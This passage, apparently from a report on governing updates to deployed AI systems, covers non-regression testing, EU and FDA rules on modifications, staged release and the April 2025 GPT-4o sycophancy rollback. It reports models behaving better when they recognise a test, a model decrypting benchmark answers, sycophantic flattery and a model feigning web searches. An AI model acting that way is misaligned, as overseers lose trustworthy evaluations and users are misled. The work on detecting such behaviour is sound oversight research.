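Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proposes a test for whether an update made a model worse overall. When two versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the difference in their error rates can't exceed ρ, the share of traffic on which they disagree. If unlabelled traffic shows that ρ is below the tolerated loss of accuracy, the update passes without any labelling.

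If ρ is larger, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In the comparison of 80 and 77 per cent, if each chat ends in a simple yes or no, the two versions would differ on about 87 of the 865 chats, and staff would have to judge only those. In Balachandran's experiments, this approach needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything, and 56 per cent of harmless updates passed without any labels. Of his 785 pairs of models, 715 were small classifiers and the other 70 were language models with at most 1.4 billion weights, so the savings may differ for a large agent. The method doesn't cover open-ended replies that a judge has to score.

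Usama and Qadir object that a useful update is meant to change decisions, so it would fail a test that limits overall disagreement. The objection applies to the first stage, which needs no labels. Request B can still pass Balachandran's labelled stage, but that would show only that the agent hadn't become less accurate overall, not that the changes were confined to returns.

In the labelled stage, staff may choose which chats to label based on the question or a model's suspicion score, but not on how the chat turned out. A customer-service team could easily break this condition by adding chats because customers complained, which would bias the sample and void the guarantee.

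### Testing each kind of traffic

Another approach tests each slice of traffic separately, much as Chishti and colleagues scored each group of prompts. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a method that releases a new version only if the evidence shows that performance has not fallen by more than a tolerated amount on any slice. Otherwise, the old version stays in use.

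They warn against a common rule that releases a version unless a test detects harm. Let D be the measured change in a slice's score, σ its standard error and ε the tolerated drop. The two rules are

no detected harm: release if D + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: release if D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

The two rules differ only in a sign, which determines whether uncertainty favours releasing the version or rejecting it. Suppose the true drop is 20 points, the tolerated drop is 5 and the standard error is 10. The version passes the first rule 56 per cent of the time and the second 0.08 per cent. A small, noisy test makes the first rule easier to pass.

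In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples in each, the no-detected-harm rule released a harmful version in 99.7 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 per cent for an exact non-inferiority test. The harm was slight. One slice fell by 0.022, against a limit of 0.020, and all the others improved. The simulation is still good evidence that the no-detected-harm rule doesn't enforce its own limit.

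Some release gates base the decision on the measured drop in test scores. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) allows a drop of at most 0.05 on each earlier release's tests and 0.02 on a set of general tasks, and reports a 95 per cent interval for the general tasks. It treats any check that was not run as failed, which is a sensible precaution. But in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a rule based on the measured drop alone released the harmful version about 41 per cent of the time.

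Testing many versions to find one that passes causes a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed at the 5 per cent level, they released at least one in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the 5 per cent among the candidates reduced this to 3.0 per cent. A team that retrains request B until one version passes has to make the same correction, or use separate data to choose one candidate before the test.

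Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tried theirs on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerated accuracy drop of 3 percentage points. The test rejected every candidate, including some that were more accurate on average. With so few examples, its general-purpose bound would have passed a candidate only if measured accuracy rose by about 38 points on every digit. Passing a candidate with no measured change would have taken about 6,700 examples per digit. More precise tests exist, but a retailer with 20 allergy chats a day can't expect to certify small changes in performance on those chats.

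### What more samples can't fix

A test covers only the behaviour that someone decided to record. If the retailer recorded only refunds and handovers, it could run a million chats without learning whether the agent had become more flattering. Similarly, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Slices have the same limitation, because a team can't check the average for Welsh-speaking customers if it never thought to separate them out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

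Traffic can also change after the test. If no kind of chat becomes more than w times as common as it was in the sample, the share of traffic affected by leakage can rise by a factor of at most w. A product recall that tripled the number of chats about heaters could raise that share from 2 per cent to 6. There is no such limit if a kind of chat was absent from the sample. Balachandran found that when traffic drifted during a test, his intervals failed to contain the changing true value 6.4 per cent of the time under gradual drift and 15.9 per cent under sudden bursts, instead of at most 5. When he repeated the experiment using only a window of recent traffic, these figures fell to 0.01 and 6.5 per cent.

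Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which was which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The scores ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Because the questions raised the possibility of a test, the scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

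A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that this study used open-weight models, and also cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change varied between models.

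The newest closed models give more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a few days' work on one task with a blatant cue, and peralice calls it tentative. It is evidence that at least one current model behaves better when told it is being tested, but not that the model does so in tests without such a cue.

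Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that recognising a test affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much those choices changed or in which direction. Without one, a reader can't correct the audit's results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra, said in remarks quoted by the AI news publication Transformer that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

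Tests can also mismeasure a model's ability if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of its test behaviour. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real chats, with order records and tool results that look like the live ones. It can also compare handoff rates in replayed and live chats. If the agent hands 4 per cent of replayed chats to staff but 9 per cent of live ones, either the traffic has shifted or the agent behaves differently with real customers. In both cases, the test result no longer describes the system in use.

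## Deciding which changes need full review

The invented retailer can't give every small edit the full set of tests that requests A, B and C call for, so it needs a rule for which changes get a full review and which get only a few standard checks. Regulators and AI developers have the same problem, and between them they have tried four kinds of rule.

### Four rules and three requests

The simplest rule is based on which part of the system a change touches. The retailer might require full review for new weights and new tools, but not for a reworded prompt. A compute rule requires full review if training the change took more than a set amount of computation. A purpose rule requires it when the system takes on a job nobody has approved it for. Under a behaviour rule, testers first run the old and new versions on a sample of chats. The change goes to full review if too many decisions outside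 its declared scope differ.

Suppose the retailer tries each request on 500 past chats and sets a limit of 5 per cent on changes to decisions that the request should not affect. In these invented results, the three-sentence limit in request A changes 7 per cent of these decisions, the fine-tune in request B changes 3 per cent, and the refund tool in request C changes 2 per cent. The table shows the level of review each rule would require.

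| Rule | A: three-sentence limit | B: fine-tune for 30-day returns | C: refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part touched | Light | Full | Full |
| Training compute | Light | Light | Light |
| Intended purpose | Light | Light | Full |
| Measured behaviour | Full | Light | Light |

No request gets the same result under all four rules. The part-touched rule exempts request A from full review because it changes only text, and the compute rule exempts every request. The result under the purpose rule depends on how the retailer worded its original approval. If the agent's approved purpose was "answering customers' questions", paying refunds is a new purpose. If it was "dealing with orders and returns", request C arguably doesn't change the purpose.

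Only the behaviour rule detects the problem with request A, but it treats all changed decisions alike, even though the 2 per cent for request C could include refunds to the wrong customers. The rule also takes more work than the others, because someone has to build and test a change before anyone can classify it. Its results are uncertain when the sample is small. With 500 chats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for request B runs from about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, and the top of that range is only just under the limit.

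### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes at the same time as for the device itself. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise generally need a new application, which the FDA calls a marketing submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

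FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, explains the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should have.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, and the criteria that the change has to meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

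If the description lists a later change, and the manufacturer has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria, the manufacturer can release the change and record it without going back to the FDA. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases they require a new submission.

The first question is about the kind of change and the second about its measured results, so a change of an approved kind can still need full review. The retailer could write a similar plan for request B, since its returns policy will probably change again. The description might cover retraining the fine-tune on the same base model whenever a return period or fee changes. The protocol would contain the data checks, the anchoring method and a 5 per cent limit on leakage. The impact assessment would include the risk that "30 days" spreads to answers about deliveries and guarantees. A fine-tune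 with 6 per cent leakage would then need full review even though it fits the description. So would one that taught the agent to negotiate discounts, however well it scored.

The FDA's rules also limit how far a device can drift. An authorised plan covers one version of the device, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to establish the plan again. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer of the newer one must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan. A series of planned changes therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. The retailer needs the same precaution, because small allowances add up over many updates.

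An early example is Caption Health's software for guiding people through a heart ultrasound scan. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan in February 2020, almost three years before Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis. The law covers all kinds of device, but the FDA said in the webinar that most of the submissions it had reviewed that included plans were for devices that use machine learning.

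A plan works best for a device with one narrow task, whose maker can list the likely changes and define good performance. The manufacturer of a heart scanner can do that more easily than the developer of a general chat assistant.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification makes it legally a new system that needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment,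 and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed.

The definition combines a purpose rule with something close to a behaviour rule, and it exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment. The Act applies this exemption specifically to systems that keep learning after release, whose changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. This resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act's requirements are less detailed than the FDA's three parts.

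The exemption gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE imagines a company that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the company starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

- using the same system for every job the company advertises
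- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, which might shift its accuracy between groups of people
- adjusting the scoring weights and the cut-off through the supplier's own settings page
- replacing the underlying language model with a newer version

Each of these changes may be substantial, depending partly on what the first assessment anticipated. The settings page is hard to cover with any rule based on which parts changed, because the system can become riskier without any change to its code or training data.

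CERRE wants guidance that leaves routine updates outside the definition of a substantial modification, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in light rules, supported or commented on the series the paper belongs to, though CERRE describes its research as independent. CERRE also acknowledges the risk that many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification, and suggests that regulators consider periodic checks for this.

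According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore run an old recruitment system for years without a conformity assessment, then need one because of a single redesign. That gives it a reason to avoid large changes or to present them as small ones.

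artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces the part of the Act that requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. They were among the guidelines the Commission planned for 2026, as listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but they don't seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission did publish draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk. In November it was still collecting comments on another document for the high-risk rules, according to European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Until the guidelines on substantial modification come out, providers have to work from the definition and from older EU guidance on product safety. That guidance at least limits the work, because after a substantial modification the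 manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

The invented retailer's agent isn't used in any of the Act's high-risk areas, so none of the three requested changes would be a substantial modification under the Act. The changes could still cause harm, but the retailer can legally decide how carefully to review them.

### A permitted update that disturbs other systems

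CERRE also imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers, each with its own conformity assessment. Before an operation, a risk-scoring system estimates how likely the patient is to die or suffer serious complications. During surgery, an anaesthesia system takes that score into account when suggesting doses. On the ward, an alarm system watches for signs that the patient is getting worse. Its limits are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients, to avoid too many alarms. A bed-management system uses the alarm system's estimates.

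The supplier of the risk-scoring system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A plan declared in advance covers the update, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the suppliers of the anaesthesia and alarm systems tested their products with the old scores. Suppose the alarm system uses its tighter limits for patients with a risk of at least 10 per cent, and the update lowers one patient's score from 12 to 8 per cent. The new score may be the better estimate, but the alarm will now go off later for that patient, so the alarm system has got worse for them even though nobody has changed it.

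The case shows that an update can be classified correctly under a rule and still have effects the rule doesn't cover, because the rule covers one system at a time. The case is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens. An impact analysis that followed recorded links would have flagged the anaesthesia and alarm systems, but only if the supplier of the risk-scoring system knew that the hospital had connected them to it. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how suppliers and customers should notify each other of changes. The retailer would have a similar problem if its warehouse had begun using the agent's notes to predict returns.

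### Systems that have no assessed baseline

Deciding whether a change is substantial requires comparing the changed system with the version that passed the first conformity assessment. A general-purpose system such as a chat assistant usually hasn't had this assessment. Its provider has not had to define one intended purpose or show that the system is suitable for it, so there is no assessed version to compare it with.

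The Act partly fills this gap because purpose alone can make a system high-risk. A company that connects a chat assistant to a tool that ranks job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has changed nothing in the assistant. The position is less clear when a company gives all its staff the same assistant and the personnel department starts using it to summarise CVs. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the May 2026 draft guidelines, pointing a person to relevant data can be merely preparatory, while a specific recommendation plays a decisive role. Summarising one CV seems closer to preparatory work, while ranking ten candidates clearly plays a decisive role.

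Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. This encourages providers to write exclusions into their terms, but customers may still use the system in the excluded ways.

Agents are harder still. CERRE describes a general assistant that gains tools and the ability to plan, then takes part in a high-risk activity while pursuing a broader task. Nobody decided to use it for that purpose, so a rule that applies only when someone decides to change the purpose would miss it. A company can deal with this more easily through permissions. For example, an assistant with no access to personnel files can't rank the staff, even if its plan calls for it.

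### One third of the original compute

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another developer's model may become a provider too. Under European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the indicative sign is training compute:

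compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original developer used. The guidelines supply fixed figures for that case, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The figures are a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

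Request B is nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Suppose the retailer trains on 2,000 chats of 500 tokens each, three times over, and its supplier's model has 100 billion weights. The fine-tune then takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

and the lower fixed figure, 3.3 × 10²², is about 18,500 times as large. Requests A and C involve no training at all.

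The one-third rule doesn't apply to the model's original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to the model after the main training run, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, however large the change. An earlier working paper had allowed for the opposite. The original provider still has its duties as provider and must keep its documentation up to date for as long as the model exists.

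In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, compliance specialists Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) criticise the threshold because a modification can change a model's behaviour and risks without using much compute. The experiments described earlier support this criticism. Small fine-tunes, and even adding an unneeded tool, changed many answers they weren't meant to affect, and some small fine-tunes caused emergent misalignment. Reviewers can therefore learn very little from training compute about how much a model's behaviour has changed.

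The argument for a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply and hard to dispute. A company can estimate compute before training starts, without test questions, a judge or an argument about what counts as a changed decision. Regulators can check the figure from a few records. The results of a behavioural test would depend on the questions, and a company could choose easy ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the threshold is deliberately high, so that most people who adapt a model don't become providers. Those who do become providers have to document only their own changes and new training data.

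Compute is hard to dispute when the figures for both the original training and the modification are known. That makes the threshold a good way to assign paperwork, but not a good test of whether a change is safe. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²³ operations and a modification uses 10²³. If the modifier knows the original figure, the threshold is 3 × 10²³ and the modification falls below it. If the supplier keeps that figure secret, the modifier has to use a threshold of 3.3 × 10²², which the modification exceeds by a factor of three, and can become a provider as a result.

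Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own name, with its own prompts and document retrieval. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model and that its product wasn't high-risk, partly because it had excluded high-risk uses, but it decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Endal and colleagues also cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg's proposal to sort changes by technique. Fine-tuning would count as substantial, while a new temperature setting, retrieval or custom instructions probably wouldn't. Under that proposal, the retailer would have to review request B closely but could approve A and C without doing so.

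### When frontier developers reassess a model

The companies that train the most capable models set their own rules for when to repeat a safety assessment, and some of these rules initially used increases in compute as a trigger. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

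Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires a new assessment when a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 relies more on regular risk reports, due every three to six months. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, smaller updates that were unexpectedly capable, and significant changes in how the company offered an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Of the three, OpenAI's framework most clearly includes changes that don't alter the model's weights.

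These rules apply to changes in what a model can do, because the companies mainly want to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. None would apply to a system-prompt line that made a programming tool 3 per cent worse. They also leave the developer to judge what is "meaningful" or "significant", and a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to decide that a change is neither.

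The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Endal and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must update its safety report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools and more computing time per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing it. A new tool can therefore trigger a reassessment under the Code, although it does not count toward the one-third rule.

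California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves the threshold for "substantially modified" to each large developer, which must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. Outsiders can at least compare that rule with what the developer later does.

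### A sorting rule for the retailer

The retailer can combine these rules. It should send a change to full review whenever the agent gains a new purpose or new powers, such as access to money or personal data, regardless of test results. Request C goes to full review immediately because the retailer knows, without measuring anything, that a mistaken refund does more harm than a mistaken sentence.

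Every other change, including prompt edits and new defaults, should go through the short behaviour test. Running 500 chats once with the new version and twice with the old one takes 1,500 replies, which requires little computing. A random sample of that size would contain only about five chats about allergies, so the team should add a fixed set of allergy and faulty-heater questions. It should also add some general questions unrelated to shopping, in case a narrow fine-tune has caused misconduct elsewhere. Any change that exceeds the limit or fails one of the safety questions goes to full review. With the invented results, that includes request A.

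The retailer can use a plan like the FDA's for changes it expects to make repeatedly. If the board has already approved such a plan for updates to the returns policy, request B needs no full review as long as its results stay within the plan's limits. Every few months, the team should also compare the current agent with the original baseline and review any difference that is too large, even though no single request caused it.

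## Sign-off, staged release and rollback

After the invented retailer tests a change, someone has to decide whether to release it, which customers get it first and when to withdraw it. OpenAI made the wrong release decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The main tests had gone well, but within days the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

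### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. For the update it discusses, the candidates included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score for the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

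Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The company called this an early assessment and published no measurements of the combinations, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The combined model went through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality.
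- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experts spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check".
- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, four employees recalled that users were also more likely to return to this version daily. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

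Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the New York Times report, says the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the company knew of the doubts and launched anyway because the user data looked good.

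The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from that period, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

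Testing the changes separately could not have revealed a fault that came from combining them, and the offline evaluations included no test for sycophancy. The A/B test was misleading because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers that users liked. Only the hands-on testers noticed the problem, and they could have stopped the launch if they had been able to hold the update for an investigation. Georgetown Law lists public test sets for sycophancy, so a follow-up test would probably not have taken long.

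A slower rollout would also have helped, because OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem but released the update to everyone in two days.

### What became of the new rules

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

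Two months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone to verify them. The company also hadn't explained who approved the April update.

OpenAI has since reported more checks on behaviour, including a mandatory alignment evaluation of its model Astra before wider use by staff. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. But in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its method for assessing harmful manipulation, a problem related to sycophancy, is still at an early stage.

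These reports are good evidence that behaviour now counts in release decisions, but weaker evidence that a tester's unease could stop a launch, a promise that would have made the difference in April 2025. Outsiders may soon know more about the tests themselves. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will share its conclusions with both the company and the public.

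### Whether approval boards prevent failures

Evidence from conventional software gives little support for responding to OpenAI's mistake with a stricter approval board. DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, found that teams needing outside approval delivered more slowly, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches are riskier. It recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests and monitoring that quickly detect bad changes.

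The book *Accelerate* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from survey data for 2014 to 2017, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* explains. These surveys can show that boards and slow delivery occur together, but not that one causes the other. Octopus Deploy mentions that some companies set up boards after a series of failures. Suppose one company has no board and 10 per cent of its changes fail. At another, 20 per cent fail until a new board halves the rate. A survey would find the same failure rate at both companies and no sign that the board had helped.

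Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none all year. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the FCA questioned whether such boards provided much assurance. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that the boards may work more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding. A high approval rate is ambiguous, though, because teams may prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them.

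Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives failure rates of 1.6 per cent for all changes and 3.8 per cent for major ones. Major changes are harder, so their higher failure rate doesn't show that approval boards do harm.

Regulated industries have other reasons to keep boards. Laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act lead companies to have different people make and approve each change, and auditors may ask for proof that managers knew about it. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* adds that formal change management suits large, infrequent changes, whose dependencies people have to work out in advance. The FCA also found that changes succeeded more often at firms with strong governance and risk management. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found in its own survey that good change management was strongly correlated with better availability,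 but sending every change to a board was not.

DORA's advice may not fully apply to AI systems, because it relies on automated tests that catch most bad changes. A program can check a refund tool's arithmetic in a second, but there is no comparably reliable test for whether an agent has become too agreeable. Anthropic's harmful length limit for Claude Code passed several weeks of internal testing. A company that drops outside approval for model changes therefore loses a check that its automated tests may not replace.

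DORA warns that people far from a change may not understand its implications, and a board that sees only test scores is in that position. In April 2025, the people who understood the update best were those who had talked to it. The retailer's board should therefore read some transcripts before it decides, including the worst ones testers found, and hear directly from someone who has used the new version.

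### Shadow running and staff use

Staged release limits how many people a wrong decision can harm. It usually begins with shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of real customers' messages but its answers go only to the testers. This reveals crashes, slow replies, higher costs and changed decisions, but not how customers would have reacted to the new answers.

OpenAI uses a similar method that replays old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. The study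 covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For prohibited content, where a comparison was possible, they were right 92 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time. Replays were less useful for misbehaviour whose rate hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change worked about as well as the replays overall.

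The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one. A replay would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

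Models also had difficulty recognising the replays as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real conversations.

Tools make shadow running harder, because a refund tool in a shadow test must not pay anyone. Another model can simulate the tool's responses instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 of their colleagues' programming sessions and used a model to judge which sessions were real and which were simulated. At first the simulation fooled the judge only 11.6 per cent of the time. That rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only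 access to other services. The retailer could similarly give its shadow agent a copy of the order records from the day of each chat.

In the next stage, staff use the new version themselves. They can hold long conversations, return after a break and notice an odd tone that nobody thought to measure. But employees know the product too well to behave like ordinary customers. The test also requires them to use the same version that customers will get. When Claude Code got worse in early 2026, many of Anthropic's staff were using test versions.

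### A small share of users, then everyone

The company then gives the new version to a small share of customers. This shows how people respond over a whole conversation, whether they come back with the same problem and what they complain about. Each customer should stay on one version, because otherwise nobody can tell which version a complaint is about.

The old version should run alongside the new one. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models, partly because users' questions changed. Reviewers who compare this week's new version with last week's old one could therefore mistake a change in traffic for a change in the agent. *Statement 35* of the Australian government's standard for AI systems requires government agencies to roll out new versions in phases and suggests splitting traffic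 between the old and new versions.

Small groups reveal only common failures. If the retailer sends 5 per cent of its 2,000 daily chats to the new version, that version handles 700 chats in a week. A failure that happens once in 1,000 chats has only about an even chance of occurring in that week, and someone would still have to notice it. At 25 per cent, the new version handles 7,000 chats in two weeks, and the failure will almost certainly occur, probably about seven times.

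Very rare failures pass through every stage. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing one, but a service that handles 500 million conversations a week should expect about 50 every week. More staging won't solve this, so a company has to deliberately search for such failures or limit what the system can do.

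A trial can also miss slow harms, because a person who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may give it high ratings for months. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial helps only if the company measures something other than whether people like the answers, such as whether the retailer's customers had to contact it again about the same problem.

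In the last stage, everyone gets the new version, and monitoring has to continue because some failures will appear only then. The company should decide before the first stage which results will halt the release, because otherwise a team that wants to launch can explain away each bad result.

### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

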